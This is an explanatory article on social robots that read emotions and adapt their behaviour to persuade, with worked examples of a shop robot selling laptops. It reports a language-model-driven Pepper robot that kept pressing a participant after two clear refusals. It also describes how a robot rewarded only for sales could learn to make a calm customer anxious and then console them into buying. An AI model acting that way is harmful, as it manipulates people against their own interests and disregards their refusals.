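# Social Robots That Read Emotions and Adapt to Persuade, Including to Sell

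## What these robots are and how they could be used to persuade

A social robot is a physical machine built mainly to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or facial expression. Some of these robots estimate what a person is feeling and adjust what they say and do in response. That can help someone keep to an exercise plan or take their medicine, and it can also help a shop sell more.

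In an invented example, a woman is looking at laptops in an electronics shop while a robot tells her about the best one on the shelf. After a pause, she quietly answers, "I suppose so." The robot's software labels her voice as discouraged. The robot stops listing specifications, slows its speech, remarks that buying a computer can be tiring and asks what she needs one for. Then it offers a cheaper model that she could pay for monthly. She asks about the battery, and the robot continues with this approach. If she had turned away, the software might have tried a discount next.

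Nobody watching could tell whether she got good service, because the robot would look and sound the same either way. The cheaper laptop may suit her better. Or the shop may earn more from the credit than from the computer, and the software may have found that discouraged customers tend to accept credit.

### Terms and machines

*Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 39 studies, uses two criteria to define a social robot. The robot must be physically present, which excludes characters on a screen, and its core purpose must be social, which excludes factory arms and machines that help patients move a limb.

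A few models recur in the research. NAO, from SoftBank Robotics, is a humanoid small enough to stand on a table, and 12 of the 39 studies used it. Pepper is a larger humanoid from the same company. Businesses use both robots to assist customers (Prescott and Robillard, 2020, *Are friends electric?*). Furhat is only a head, with an animated face projected onto a mask and a motorised neck that lets it turn and nod (*FurChat*, 2023).

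Emotion recognition software estimates a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice, words or pulse. The estimate can be wrong, because no sensor measures a feeling directly. In *Affective Computing*, the 1995 report that gave the field its name, Rosalind Picard asked readers to treat "recognizing emotions" as shorthand for measuring behaviour that probably goes with an emotion.

Simulated empathy is behaviour that looks like understanding or sharing someone's feelings, with no claim that the machine feels anything. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) apply to robots a distinction psychologists make between two kinds of human empathy. Affective empathy is automatically mirroring another person's emotion. Cognitive empathy is understanding someone's state of mind by taking their perspective. A robot can imitate either. The shop robot imitates affective empathy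 if it lowers its voice when the customer's voice drops, and cognitive empathy if it remarks that she has probably heard too many numbers for one day.

Persuasion is harder to define because researchers disagree about what counts as persuasion. Siegel (2009), in *Persuasive Robotics*, the MIT thesis that coined that phrase, required that persuasion be intentional and that the person being persuaded know about the attempt and be able to refuse. The Stanford researcher BJ Fogg, in his book *Persuasive Technology*, ruled out coercion and deception. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, define persuasion much more broadly, as the process of creating or modifying emotions, thoughts or behaviour.

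By Siegel's definition, the shop robot may not be persuading its customer, since she may not know that software is grading her voice. Persuasion can also be defined more broadly, as any non-forcible attempt to change what someone believes, feels or does. This definition is more useful for describing the technology because it leaves open whether the influence is fair. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

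### The loop

Roboticists have long described the control of a robot as a cycle of sensing, thinking and acting. A robot that adapts to emotion runs a longer version of it:

1. Sense: cameras and microphones record the person's face, voice and words.
2. Estimate the emotion: software turns the recording into a label such as "sad", or into scores for how pleasant and how agitated the state is.
3. Choose an action: software picks what it rates as most likely to bring some goal nearer.
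4. Express it: the robot speaks, moves or changes its face.
5. Observe the result: the sensors record what the person does next, which might be a smile, a purchase or a walk to the door.
6. Adjust: software revises its estimate, its next action, or the rule by which it picks actions.

Pang, Kennington and Kawahara (2026), in *Closing the Affective Loop*, built most of this into Misty II, a programmable robot. A speech recogniser transcribes what the person says. The system then scores the words for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how much in control), using a list of human ratings for more than 20,000 English words. Meanwhile, another program estimates emotion from the person's face, using the robot's camera.

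All these scores go into a prompt for a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate replies. The prompt also includes scores for the robot's own previous words and gestures. The model returns an emotion label and a reply of no more than 15 words. Another program turns the label into a sequence of movements. Software then scores the new reply and movements, and those scores go into the next prompt.

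To see whether the person had cheered up, the researchers compared the valence of the person's words from one turn to the next. If *v*ₜ is the valence at turn *t*, and falls below zero when the words are unpleasant, their measure of recovery is

*R*ₜ = |min(*v*ₜ, 0)| − |min(*v*ₜ₊₁, 0)|

A speaker who moves from −0.6 to −0.2 scores 0.4 for recovery. Average recovery was 0.339 with the full system and 0.151 with a version that used the person's words but not the emotion scores. Only five people took part, for five minutes with each version, and milder words don't always mean a better mood. The researchers calculated recovery from the logs afterwards. During the conversation, Misty's software responded to each new estimate but did not learn which replies had helped. To make it learn this, a designer would have to turn a score like recovery into a reward, the number that a learning system is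 built to increase.

### Who sets the goal

One line of the Misty robot's prompt sets its goal by describing it as "an attentive listener providing emotional support to the speaker". A shop could keep the microphone, camera, emotion scores and sympathetic gestures but replace that line with an instruction to sell the extended warranty, and its managers would then track sales instead of distress.

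In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a language model ran the robot Pepper under a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) that told it to persuade. Pepper gave reasons in almost every attempt and usually proposed a specific change in Swiss francs. It kept pressing one participant after two clear refusals, but in two other conversations it stopped trying to persuade even though the participant had asked for its opinion. Whoever writes the goal therefore does not fully control the behaviour. Vonschallen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that language models generate replies by probability, so designers can steer them through their training and the information they receive but cannot dictate the result.

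Many uses of these robots are benign. In the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, robots promoted physical activity (22 studies) and a better diet (nine) by giving instructions, suggesting a drink of water or telling people how they were doing. In *Empathic Grounding* (2024), a Furhat robot asked people pain-assessment questions and reacted to each answer with words, expressions and nods that software generated automatically. A person watching by video decided when to move on to the next question. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a human operator remotely controls some or all of what a robot does. Much of what researchers know about how people react to these robots comes from such experiments.

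Even when a robot is meant to care for people, it may be unclear whose goal it pursues. In *CASIE*, Vasiliu, Cortis and colleagues propose a design for emotion-aware robots in healthcare. Its planner looks for the actions most likely to reach a goal "set by the robot users", and the paper describes two groups of users. The robot looks after the well-being of patients and residents and keeps them in touch with other people, while nurses, doctors and relatives use it as a tool and assign it tasks.

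Those two groups can want different things. A man recovering from a hip operation may want to stay in bed while his physiotherapist wants him to walk. A robot that waits until he sounds cheerful and then suggests a trip down the corridor is pursuing her goal, at least that afternoon. The case looks harmless because he presumably wants to walk again too, and would say so if asked. In the shop, the two sides' goals overlap less. The customer wants a laptop that suits her and the owner wants revenue. One sale can satisfy both, but a robot with a sales target has no reason to stop persuading her when a sale would satisfy only the owner.

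### Where the idea came from

Picard's 1995 report already described a version of the loop. One of her examples was a computer piano teacher that sets harder exercises while the pupil is interested, and slows down and offers encouragement when it detects frustration and many errors. A student asked her whether such research was better left alone. She replied that the worst outcome might be the manipulation of emotions for malicious purposes, but that cinema, music, marketing and politics already did this, so computers might as well be used to understand it better. She thought computers clearly influenced their users' emotions, and that the open questions were how deliberately and directly they did so, and for what purpose. She also proposed that a computer that reads emotions should show its user what it has read.

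The model in robotics was Kismet, which Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the 1990s. Kismet had no language, but Lim and Yalçin recount that it responded to people with posture, tone of voice and facial expression.

The study of persuasion by computer developed separately. *Captology* (Fogg, 1997) named the field using the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies", and noted that education, advertising and health promotion had all touched on the subject without focusing on it. For years, the technologies studied were mostly those with screens.

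*Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009) reports an experiment at the Museum of Science in Boston. Visitors spent about five minutes with a humanoid robot, which made a spoken appeal and then asked for a donation. More than 300 people took part, according to the MIT Media Lab's project page, also titled *Persuasive Robotics*. The researchers varied whether the robot had a male or female voice, how close visitors were to it, whether it offered them a handshake, and whether they were led to believe that it acted on its own or that a person controlled it. Men were more likely to give money to the robot with the female voice, while women showed little preference.

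The experiment that launched persuasive robotics tested how a robot's appearance and manner affect compliance. The researchers did not vary whether the robot responded to a visitor's emotions, so the results are not evidence about whether emotional adaptation affects compliance.

Robots in the following decade still expressed more than they understood. Prescott and Robillard wrote in 2020 that a social robot could seem to talk like an adult while understanding less of the situation than a two-year-old. Large language models have since closed much of that gap in conversation. Lim and Yalçin write that these models produce replies that fit the context and resemble human emotional understanding, but that it is still difficult to time a robot's speech and movement to a live conversation.

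### Reading, displaying and adapting

Displaying emotion and reading it are separate abilities, though people who write about "emotional robots" often treat them as one. Picard's example of a machine that displays emotion without reading any was the Macintosh of her day, which showed a smiling face when the user put in a disk. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025) treats expressiveness, the capacity to convey social and emotional information without words, as a separate ability. A camera that logs shoppers' moods for the manager reads emotion but displays none.

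A robot that can read and express emotions also needs a way to adapt its behaviour to what it reads. Otherwise, it may smile at everyone alike. Lim and Yalçin regard this link, more than the expression itself, as the key to modelling empathy. Matching a person's emotion is not always enough. They describe MAX, an animated game-playing character that cheered when its human opponent won, which players found odd in a competitor.

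Evidence that a robot has one of these abilities does not show that it has another. People may find a robot irritating even if its software labels faces correctly, and they may like a smiling robot that does not detect their emotions at all. To test whether adapting makes a difference, an experimenter has to keep the robot's display much the same and vary only whether it responds to the person's emotion.

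The Misty study came fairly close to that, since both versions used the same robot and nearly the same prompt. The version with emotion scores got a higher overall rating, 5.10 against 4.75 on a seven-point scale, but both versions scored 5.60 on the statement that the robot had displayed empathy. Five participants are too few to settle anything, and the language model could have inferred much of their emotion from their words alone. Still, the tie suggests that a robot can seem empathetic without a separate reading of emotion.

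In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025) had the robot NAO talk to 42 university students in Turin about sleep and coffee during exams. NAO matched its replies to the emotion in some students' words and gave the others neutral replies. Students who heard the matched replies found NAO more empathetic and attributed more of a mental life to it, but they moved no closer to its views. The gain in perceived empathy could have come from the matching or from showing any emotion, because the neutral NAO did neither. Separating the two would take a third group whose replies from NAO were equally emotional but didn't match their mood.

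## How a robot estimates what a person feels

A robot can estimate what someone feels from their face, voice, words, posture and pulse. Its cameras can record posture, and a wristband can measure pulse, though few customers would wear one while shopping for a laptop. Some systems use only one type of signal, as NAO did in the Turin experiment, where it relied on words alone.

The robot has to estimate a person's feelings quickly. Vasiliu and colleagues note that people can begin a reply within 250 milliseconds, while extracting emotional features from speech can take several dozen seconds per utterance. Neural networks can remove most of that delay.

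### From a signal to a label

A feature is a number that summarises one property of a recording. For the voice, common features are pitch, loudness, speaking rate and jitter, which is the tiny variation in pitch from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. For the face, many systems measure action units, the movements of particular muscles around the eyes, nose and mouth.

Srivastava, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026), in *MAJIC*, worked with a less usual signal, the motion of the jaw, which they recorded with a small sensor worn near the jaw joint. One of their features measures how abruptly the jaw moves. If *x*ᵢ is the sensor's *i*-th reading and there are *N* readings, then

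sharpness = (1/*N*) Σ |*x*ᵢ₊₂ − 2*x*ᵢ₊₁ + *x*ᵢ|

The readings 0, 1, 2 add nothing to the sum because they rise steadily, while the readings 0, 4, 0 add 8. Angry speech gave high values, and sad or neutral speech gave low ones.

A classifier turns such features into a label. Engineers train it on recordings that people have labelled, and for each new recording it outputs a probability for every emotion on its list. The classifier in *MAJIC* used jaw and voice features together and reached 93% accuracy on six categories, though only 20 people took part and the system needed a little training data from each.

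Many newer systems skip the hand-made features and use a multimodal model, which is a large language model that accepts images, and sometimes sound, along with text. It can answer a question about a video clip directly, but it usually receives only a sample of the video. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *ReactionBench*, extracted one frame per second, so a half-second grimace can fall between two frames.

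Most systems choose from a list of categories, often anger, joy, sadness, fear, disgust, surprise and neutral. Others, including Misty's software, rate the person on scales of valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how excited the person is). Anger and sadness both have low valence, but anger has higher arousal. Scales make it easy to track small changes from one sentence to the next, but they can give similar scores to states that call for different replies. For example, a frightened customer and an angry one can both score low on valence and high on arousal.

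### Combining channels, context and memory

When each channel has its own classifier, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted average of their probabilities. For an emotion *e*,

*P*(*e*) = *w*₁*P*face(*e*) + *w*₂*P*voice(*e*) + *w*₃*P*words(*e*)

The weights add up to 1, and the designer gives more weight to channels that have proved more reliable.

In an invented example, the face classifier gives the customer who said "I suppose so" a 0.2 probability of being discouraged, the voice classifier gives 0.7 and the word classifier gives 0.5. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the combined probability is 0.06 + 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.49. If the same classifiers give "calm" 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, its combined probability is 0.35, so the software labels her discouraged. If she then bends over the keyboard and the camera loses her face, the software can drop the face score and rescale the other two weights.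 Losing that low score raises "discouraged" to 0.61, even though she is no more discouraged than before.

Averaging separate estimates from words and voice also fails when the mismatch between them shows what the person feels. Someone who says "wonderful" in a flat voice on hearing about a delivery fee is probably annoyed, but averaging the cheerful word with the bored voice may give a result of mildly content. A model that processes words and voice together can learn what that combination usually means.

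In *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025), models scored higher when reading emotion from video (55.6%) or text (54.8%) than from audio (47.2%). In the best of the three ways of combining these channels, software first collected emotional clues, and a language model then inferred an emotion from them.

Context helps a robot interpret an ambiguous signal. A long silence after the robot names a price probably means something different from a long silence while the customer reads a label. What happened earlier in the interaction also helps. *EmoS* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on monologues from films and television dramas. Models that could take in very long stretches of material caught 82% of the points at which the speaker's emotion changed.

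Memory of a particular person gives the software a baseline. If *x* is today's measurement, and *μ* and *σ* are that person's usual average and spread, the software can work with

*z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*

A robot can infer little about a stranger's feelings from a voice pitch of 165 hertz. If it knows that a woman's voice averages 180 hertz with a standard deviation of 10, it can tell that 165 is noticeably lower than usual for her (*z* = −1.5). A robot in someone's home can build up a record of their usual pitch, but a shop robot mostly meets people for the first time.

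### How accurate current systems are

Published emotion-recognition scores range from below 40% to above 90%, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 multimodal models on 6,500 short clips. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.3% on recognition. Guo and colleagues later measured about 61% for Gemini-3 on a different set of clips with seven possible emotions, and the model labeled too many clips "neutral". Another model, Qwen-3, reached 70.3% after extra training on Guo and colleagues' data.

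*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about the emotion a person in a video was expressing. GPT-5.4 answered 70.4% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 67.3%. On questions that compared two videos, GPT-5.4 answered only 52.1% correctly. Guessing would score about 40% on either kind of question. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the best software now probably does at least this well.

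AffectGPT, a model built specifically for emotion, is the clearest example of how little a score on one test carries over to another. *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026) reports that a rival specialist model scored 78.9% on a benchmark called MER-UniBench, roughly 4% better than AffectGPT. That puts AffectGPT at about 75% on a benchmark its own developers created. It scored 11.9% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. In those by Gao and colleagues, it scored 40.0% on expressed emotion, which is no better than guessing.

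A large share of the test material is acted. The clips in *EmoS* include scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, whose actors had reason to make their characters' feelings obvious. When Srivastava and colleagues tested a leading voice-based system on ordinary speakers instead of professional actors, its accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. The accuracy of a system that combined voice and text fell from 88% to 44%. The ordinary speakers were still expressing emotions on request, so these figures don't measure how well the systems recognize spontaneous emotions.

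People find mild expressions harder to identify as well. Listeners to the Thai recordings in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) identified 88% of strongly acted emotions but 69% of weakly acted ones. The weakly acted recordings are the better guide to how customers sound in a shop, since most customers don't show strong emotion there.

Researchers have begun to use spontaneous speech. A challenge at the 2025 Interspeech conference drew on podcasts, where neutral and weak emotions dominate. But the organisers excluded clips from the test set if the annotators could not agree on one emotion, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), whereas a robot also has to deal with customers who are hard to read.

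People often disagree about which emotion a clip shows. On the 4,403 Chinese clips in *EmoS*, all three annotators chose the same one of the seven basic labels only 45% of the time. Guo and colleagues also rechecked earlier researchers' labels for the *Friends* clips and changed 24% of them. So a model's "wrong" answer may be one that a reasonable person gave, and a score of 100% would mean that the model matched the labels chosen by one particular group of people.

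### What a claim of 90% leaves out

The Chinese robot maker UBTECH launched its U1 series of lifelike humanoids on 30 June 2026, with prices from 119,800 yuan. It advertises them for companionship, emotional support, reception and hospitality work. The company says its software recognizes more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy, but its press release describes no test (UBTECH, 2026).

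China Services Info's *researchers break robot emotional barrier* describes a system from a Chinese university that recognised seven basic emotions with 95% accuracy, but 15 compound ones, such as "happily surprised", with 70%. Finer labels are harder because closely related emotions look alike. UBTECH's figure would therefore be remarkable, since it covers more labels than either of these tasks, with accuracy close to that of the easier one.

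To judge an accuracy figure, a buyer needs to know whether the people in the test were acting, whether the software was trained on data from those same people, and who decided what they felt. The mix of emotions in the test matters just as much. If nine in ten people were calm, a program that labelled everyone "calm" would be 90% accurate but would never detect any other emotion.

The Chinese newspaper 经济参考报, in *机器人产业掘金“情绪经济”* (2026), repeated UBTECH's figure, also without citing a test to support it. In the same article, Cong Dachao named memory, reasoning and understanding emotion as the main weaknesses of companion robots. Cong heads home-robot strategy at Haier, an appliance company that makes a companion robot.

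Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead a shop that mainly wants to know how often the robot is right when it judges a customer to be sad. Suppose 200 of 1,000 shoppers are sad, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It classifies 88% of all shoppers correctly, but only 160 of the 240 shoppers it flags, or about 67%, are sad.

| | Flagged as sad | Not flagged | Total |
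|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not sad | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The detector classifies 880 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 88%. But only 160 of the 240 people it flags as sad are actually sad. The robot therefore uses its sympathetic voice with 80 people who are not sad, a third of those flagged.

The result depends heavily on how many people are sad to begin with. If *b* is the share who are sad, *s* the share of sad people the detector catches and *f* the share of others it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

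*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* = 0.2, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, this gives 67%. If only 50 of the 1,000 shoppers are sad, the same detector catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 others. Only 30% of its flags are then correct, even though its overall accuracy rises to 89.5%.

### Whether expressions reveal feelings

The example assumes that somebody knows which shoppers are sad. In most of the tests above, the "correct" answer is what observers thought the person felt, and observers can make the same mistakes as the software.

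In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and challenged the idea that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. Barrett said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl, on average, about 25% of the time when they are angry. They may cry, smile or widen their eyes instead, and they also scowl when they are not angry.

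These are the shop detector's two error rates. Software that treated every scowl as anger would miss three in four angry people, and it would also flag customers squinting at small print. The objection is that, although a face carries some information, a given expression isn't reliable and specific enough to identify a feeling by itself. Higher benchmark scores don't answer this objection if the people who labelled the clips also treated scowls as anger.

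A robot doesn't have to rely on the face alone to estimate what a person feels. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, argue for studying how people express emotion with the whole body and in context. A robot with a camera, a microphone and a record of the conversation has more information than a photograph of a scowl provides. But the extra information is useful here only if it improves estimates of what people feel, and few datasets record what people feel.

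*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) used 45,231 webcam recordings of people who watched short videos and reported their own feelings. When the researchers averaged the expressions of everyone who had watched a given video, they could predict the average reported feeling well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's expression were only modestly accurate. The researchers had told participants to react expressively, and several of them worked at Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-measuring software.

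Faces carry information about feelings, but much of it appears only when averaged across many people. That may be enough for a film studio testing a comedy on a large audience, but a shop robot has to estimate what a single customer feels.

Estimating emotion from voice and words has a similar problem. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them against other speakers' ratings of their own feelings just after a monologue. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, a voice model scored 0.48 for arousal against observers' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, most models scored around 0.3 against the speakers' ratings.

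Models agreed with speakers on valence much more when the subject mattered to the speaker. The researchers had a language model rate each monologue's personal significance from 1 to 5. At level 5, one model's agreement with the speaker reached 0.8, while at levels 1 and 2 agreement was close to zero. A robot may therefore judge someone's feelings about a bereavement much better than their feelings about a laptop. The researchers left arousal out of this comparison because it remained too unpredictable.

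Software that uses context may infer the feeling from the situation and ignore the person. Zhao and colleagues showed models a recording of an online creator reacting to a video, together with four moments from that video, and asked which moment had caused the reaction. The best model was right 50.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. GPT-5 showed no detectable loss of performance when the researchers substituted a different reaction, so it seems to have made little use of the reaction. A shop robot with the same fault would treat every customer who had just heard a high price as disappointed, even one who had expected to pay more.

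### Culture, age and disability

Software misreads emotions more often in some groups of people than in others. Cowen and colleagues found that participants in Japan, North America and Europe used similar facial movements for 12 kinds of emotion, but that many of the movements differed in intensity between Japan and the West. If engineers set the threshold for a "smile" using American faces, the software will misjudge some Japanese customers even though their smiles have the same shape. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, compared with 1,332 in the English-language sample, so the evidence that a difference exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

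Measuring each person against their own cultural group could correct for this. But a robot would first have to guess the group, perhaps from a customer's looks or accent, and a woman from Osaka who grew up in Chicago would get the wrong correction. A personal baseline avoids that problem, if the robot has enough data on her to set one. Language is another difficulty. Vasiliu and colleagues point out that developers lack enough data to analyse emotion in many languages other than English.

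It is easier to explain why age and disability should cause errors than to say how large those errors are. The English-language participants in the study by Cowen and colleagues were 32 years old on average, and a system that learns mainly from young faces may mistake the lines of an older face for a frown. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, so a contented person looks blank or sad. A stroke can slow someone's speech or leave one side of the mouth drooping. Some autistic people use eye contact and tone of voice in ways that a model trained on other people would misread. Vasiliu and colleagues also note that expressions of emotion vary with particular illnesses, which matters in the hospitals and nursing homes where they want robots to work.

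An average error rate can hide all of this. Suppose eight of the 800 shoppers who were not sad have Parkinson's disease, and the detector wrongly flags five of them as sad because their faces move so little. False alarms rise from 80 to about 84, and the error rate among people who are not sad rises from 10% to 10.5%. The manager would hardly notice the change, but those five customers could get the sympathetic voice every time they came in.

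## How the robot chooses behaviour to reach a goal

A robot chooses its next action from what it has observed, using a rule that roboticists call a policy. The policy might turn an estimate such as "discouraged, 0.49" into a slower voice, a question or a discount. A designer can write the policy by hand, keep a record of which tactics work on which people, let software learn from the results of its own attempts, or leave the choice to a language model.

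### Fixed rules, and what one could earn

Under one possible fixed rule, the shop robot slows down and sympathises if the detector flags a customer as sad, and otherwise describes the laptop. Anyone can read and check such a rule, and the robot applies it the same way every time. But whoever writes the rule has to know beforehand how customers will react.

Suppose the shop does know. As before, 200 of every 1,000 shoppers are sad, and the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, who are calm. The shop has measured how often each group buys:

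| | After plain information | After sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Calm shoppers | 10% | 8% |
| Sad shoppers | 6% | 12% |

If the robot gives everyone plain information, 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 6% = 9.2% of shoppers buy. If it sympathises with everyone, only 8.8% do. A robot that always knew who was sad would sell to 10.4%. With the imperfect detector, the robot sells to 10.0%:

| | Shoppers | Approach | Share who buy | Sales |
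|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad, flagged | 160 | Sympathy | 12% | 19.2 |
| Sad, missed | 40 | Information | 6% | 2.4 |
| Calm, wrongly flagged | 80 | Sympathy | 8% | 6.4 |
| Calm, not flagged | 720 | Information | 10% | 72.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 10.0% | 100.0 |

Using the detector leads to eight more sales per 1,000 shoppers than giving everyone plain information. The whole gain comes from sad customers, whose purchases rise by 80%, from 12 to 21.6. Purchases by calm customers fall from 80 to 78.4 because the robot sympathises with some of them by mistake. The manager sees total sales grow by about 9%, but the sales figures don't record whether the sad customers still wanted the laptop a week later.

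Nor does the detector have to be good. A third of its flags are wrong and it misses one sad customer in five, yet the shop still gets two-thirds of the extra sales that perfect detection would bring. A correct flag raises the chance of a sale by six percentage points and a false one lowers it by only two. If *b* is again the share of shoppers who are sad, *s* the share of them the detector catches and *f* the share of others it wrongly flags, adapting increases sales whenever

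6*bs* > 2(1 − *b*)*f*

This means that more than a quarter of the flags must be correct, and 67% of this detector's are. Its false-alarm rate could rise from 10% to 60% before the extra sales disappeared. Even if every calm customer who got sympathy by mistake refused to buy, the shop would lose 8 sales and gain 9.6. A shop therefore has little commercial reason to wait for more accurate emotion recognition.

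Adapting isn't worthwhile when the flags are hardly better than chance. If the detector flagged people at random, it would be right 20% of the time, and the shop would sell less than with no detector. Even with the original detector, the shop loses sales if fewer than 4% of shoppers are sad, because false alarms then lose more sales than correct flags gain. It also loses sales if sympathy raises sad customers' buying rate by less than one percentage point. The profit on eight sales also has to cover the cost of the cameras, the software and any returned laptops.

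If the detector outputs a reliable probability of sadness instead of a yes-or-no flag, the same arithmetic gives the cut-off. The shop sells most when the robot sympathises with anyone whose chance of being sad is above 25%, which would include many people who are probably not sad.

### Profiles of what works on whom

A real shop would have to find out those buying rates, which could differ between customers because some people resent expert advice that others follow. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) cites earlier work in which appeals to authority raised compliance on average but could backfire for up to 35% of people. To address this, the paper proposes a persuasion profile, a set of estimates of how well each tactic works on one person.

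To build a profile of a person, a system has to recognise them when they return, have several ways of asking for the same thing, and measure whether the request worked. Kaptein and van Halteren illustrate this with a hotel that wants visitors to use the revolving door, which keeps the heat in. A camera recognises a returning visitor, a screen shows the message most likely to work on that visitor, and the camera records which door the visitor takes.

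The software has to combine what it knows about this visitor with what it knows about everyone else. If the visitor has seen a message *n* times and complied *k* times, the estimate of its success rate is

(*k* + *Mμ*) / (*n* + *M*)

where *μ* is the message's average success rate among all visitors and *M* is the number of observations that this average counts for. Suppose an authority message works 70% of the time in general, *M* is 10, and this visitor has complied three times out of ten. The estimate is (3 + 7)/20, or 50%. For a stranger, *n* and *k* are zero and the estimate is simply 70%. A shop robot, which mostly meets strangers, would depend on the average for nearly everyone.

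Always using the tactic with the highest estimated success rate is risky, because its early successes may have been luck. Kaptein and van Halteren's software treats each success rate as a range of plausible values, draws one value at random from each range, and uses the tactic with the highest draw. A tactic with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and the software keeps trying it. As evidence accumulates, the ranges narrow and the software uses the best tactic almost every time.

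A six-month trial of this approach included 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service. The users wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Those who forgot got an email reminder. Some got the standard email and some got a version that appealed to authority. For others, the software chose an appeal to scarcity, authority or the example of other users, or no appeal. It chose either at random or according to the person's profile.

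Users uploaded their data within a day of opening 28.5% of the standard reminders and 26.3% of those personalised using the profiles, a difference that could be due to chance. With repeated use, the personalised reminders lost their effect more slowly than the standard or authority versions, but not clearly more slowly than the randomly chosen appeals, so variety may explain much of the benefit. The authority version had the lowest success rate, 24.2%, although people in a pretest had rated it the most motivating.

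Results from online shops are more favourable. ESSEC Knowledge's *Selling in the digital age* describes three field experiments, with a seller of bath products, a small lingerie shop and a flash-sale site. In the first two, the software put "our choice", "best seller" or "limited availability" above a product, or left the label off. Labels chosen to suit the customer worked better than random labels, which worked better than none. *Automated adaptive selling*, by Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen, presents this as a way to automate what good salespeople do face to face. The measure was clicks, though, and customers may not buy what they click on. An earlier test by Kaptein, in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, did report higher revenue.

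None of these systems estimated emotion. A profile records a fairly lasting trait, such as a preference for bestsellers, whereas a mood may change before the customer pays. ESSEC Knowledge suggests that future studies could also measure facial expressions, which would make the method similar to the shop robot's.

### Learning from each sale

A contextual bandit is a program that learns which action works best in which situation. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to spend money trying each one to find out which pays best. "Contextual" means that the program observes something about the situation before it chooses an action.

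For the shop robot, the context *c* is whether the detector has flagged the customer, and the action *a* is information or sympathy. The reward *r* is 1 if the customer buys and 0 if not. The program keeps an estimate *Q*(*c*, *a*) of the average reward for each combination, and after each customer it updates the one it has just tried:

*Q*(*c*, *a*) ← *Q*(*c*, *a*) + *α*[*r* − *Q*(*c*, *a*)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the outcome and the estimate, and *α* sets how much one customer's response can change the estimate. If the estimate is 0.10 and *α* is 0.05, a sale raises the estimate to 0.145 and a refusal lowers it to 0.095. The program mostly picks the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other.

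With the invented buying rates, the estimates would settle near 10.7% for sympathy and 7.3% for information among flagged customers, and near 8.2% and 9.8% among the rest. The program would end up with the same rule a designer could have written by hand, without anyone programming in that sympathy sells to sad people. By a common statistical rule of thumb, being reasonably sure of the difference among flagged customers would take about 2,400 of them, or some 10,000 shoppers in all. A chain could reach that number much faster by pooling the data from all its robots.

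The program doesn't use the meaning of the word "sad" either, so it would learn the same behaviour if the flag were called "group B". If the detector mostly reacted to tiredness, or to the stiff faces of people with Parkinson's disease, the program would learn whatever sold best to tired or ill people.

A bandit treats each choice as separate, but a sales conversation has several steps. Asking "What do you need it for?" sells nothing by itself, though it may make the next suggestion more persuasive. Reinforcement learning handles this by giving an action credit for the situation it leads to:

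*Q*(*c*, *a*) ← *Q*(*c*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*c*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*c*, *a*)]

Here *c*′ is the new situation, "max" picks the best action *a*′ available there, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If the question usually leads to a situation in which 15% of customers buy, part of that situation's value counts towards the question's own value.

This can also reward a robot for making a customer's mood worse. In the invented figures, a sad customer who gets sympathy buys 12% of the time, and a calm customer who gets information buys 10% of the time. If sadness caused by the robot had the same effect as any other sadness, a program rewarded only for sales could sell more by first telling a calm customer how often old laptops fail just before a deadline, and then consoling them. Designers can prevent this by changing the reward, one of the safeguards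 discussed later.

### Giving a language model instructions

Bandit algorithms choose from a short list of actions, whereas a language model can compose any reply. A shop can therefore put the emotion estimate and a sales goal into the model's instructions and leave the rest to the model. The designer then mainly controls the information the model receives.

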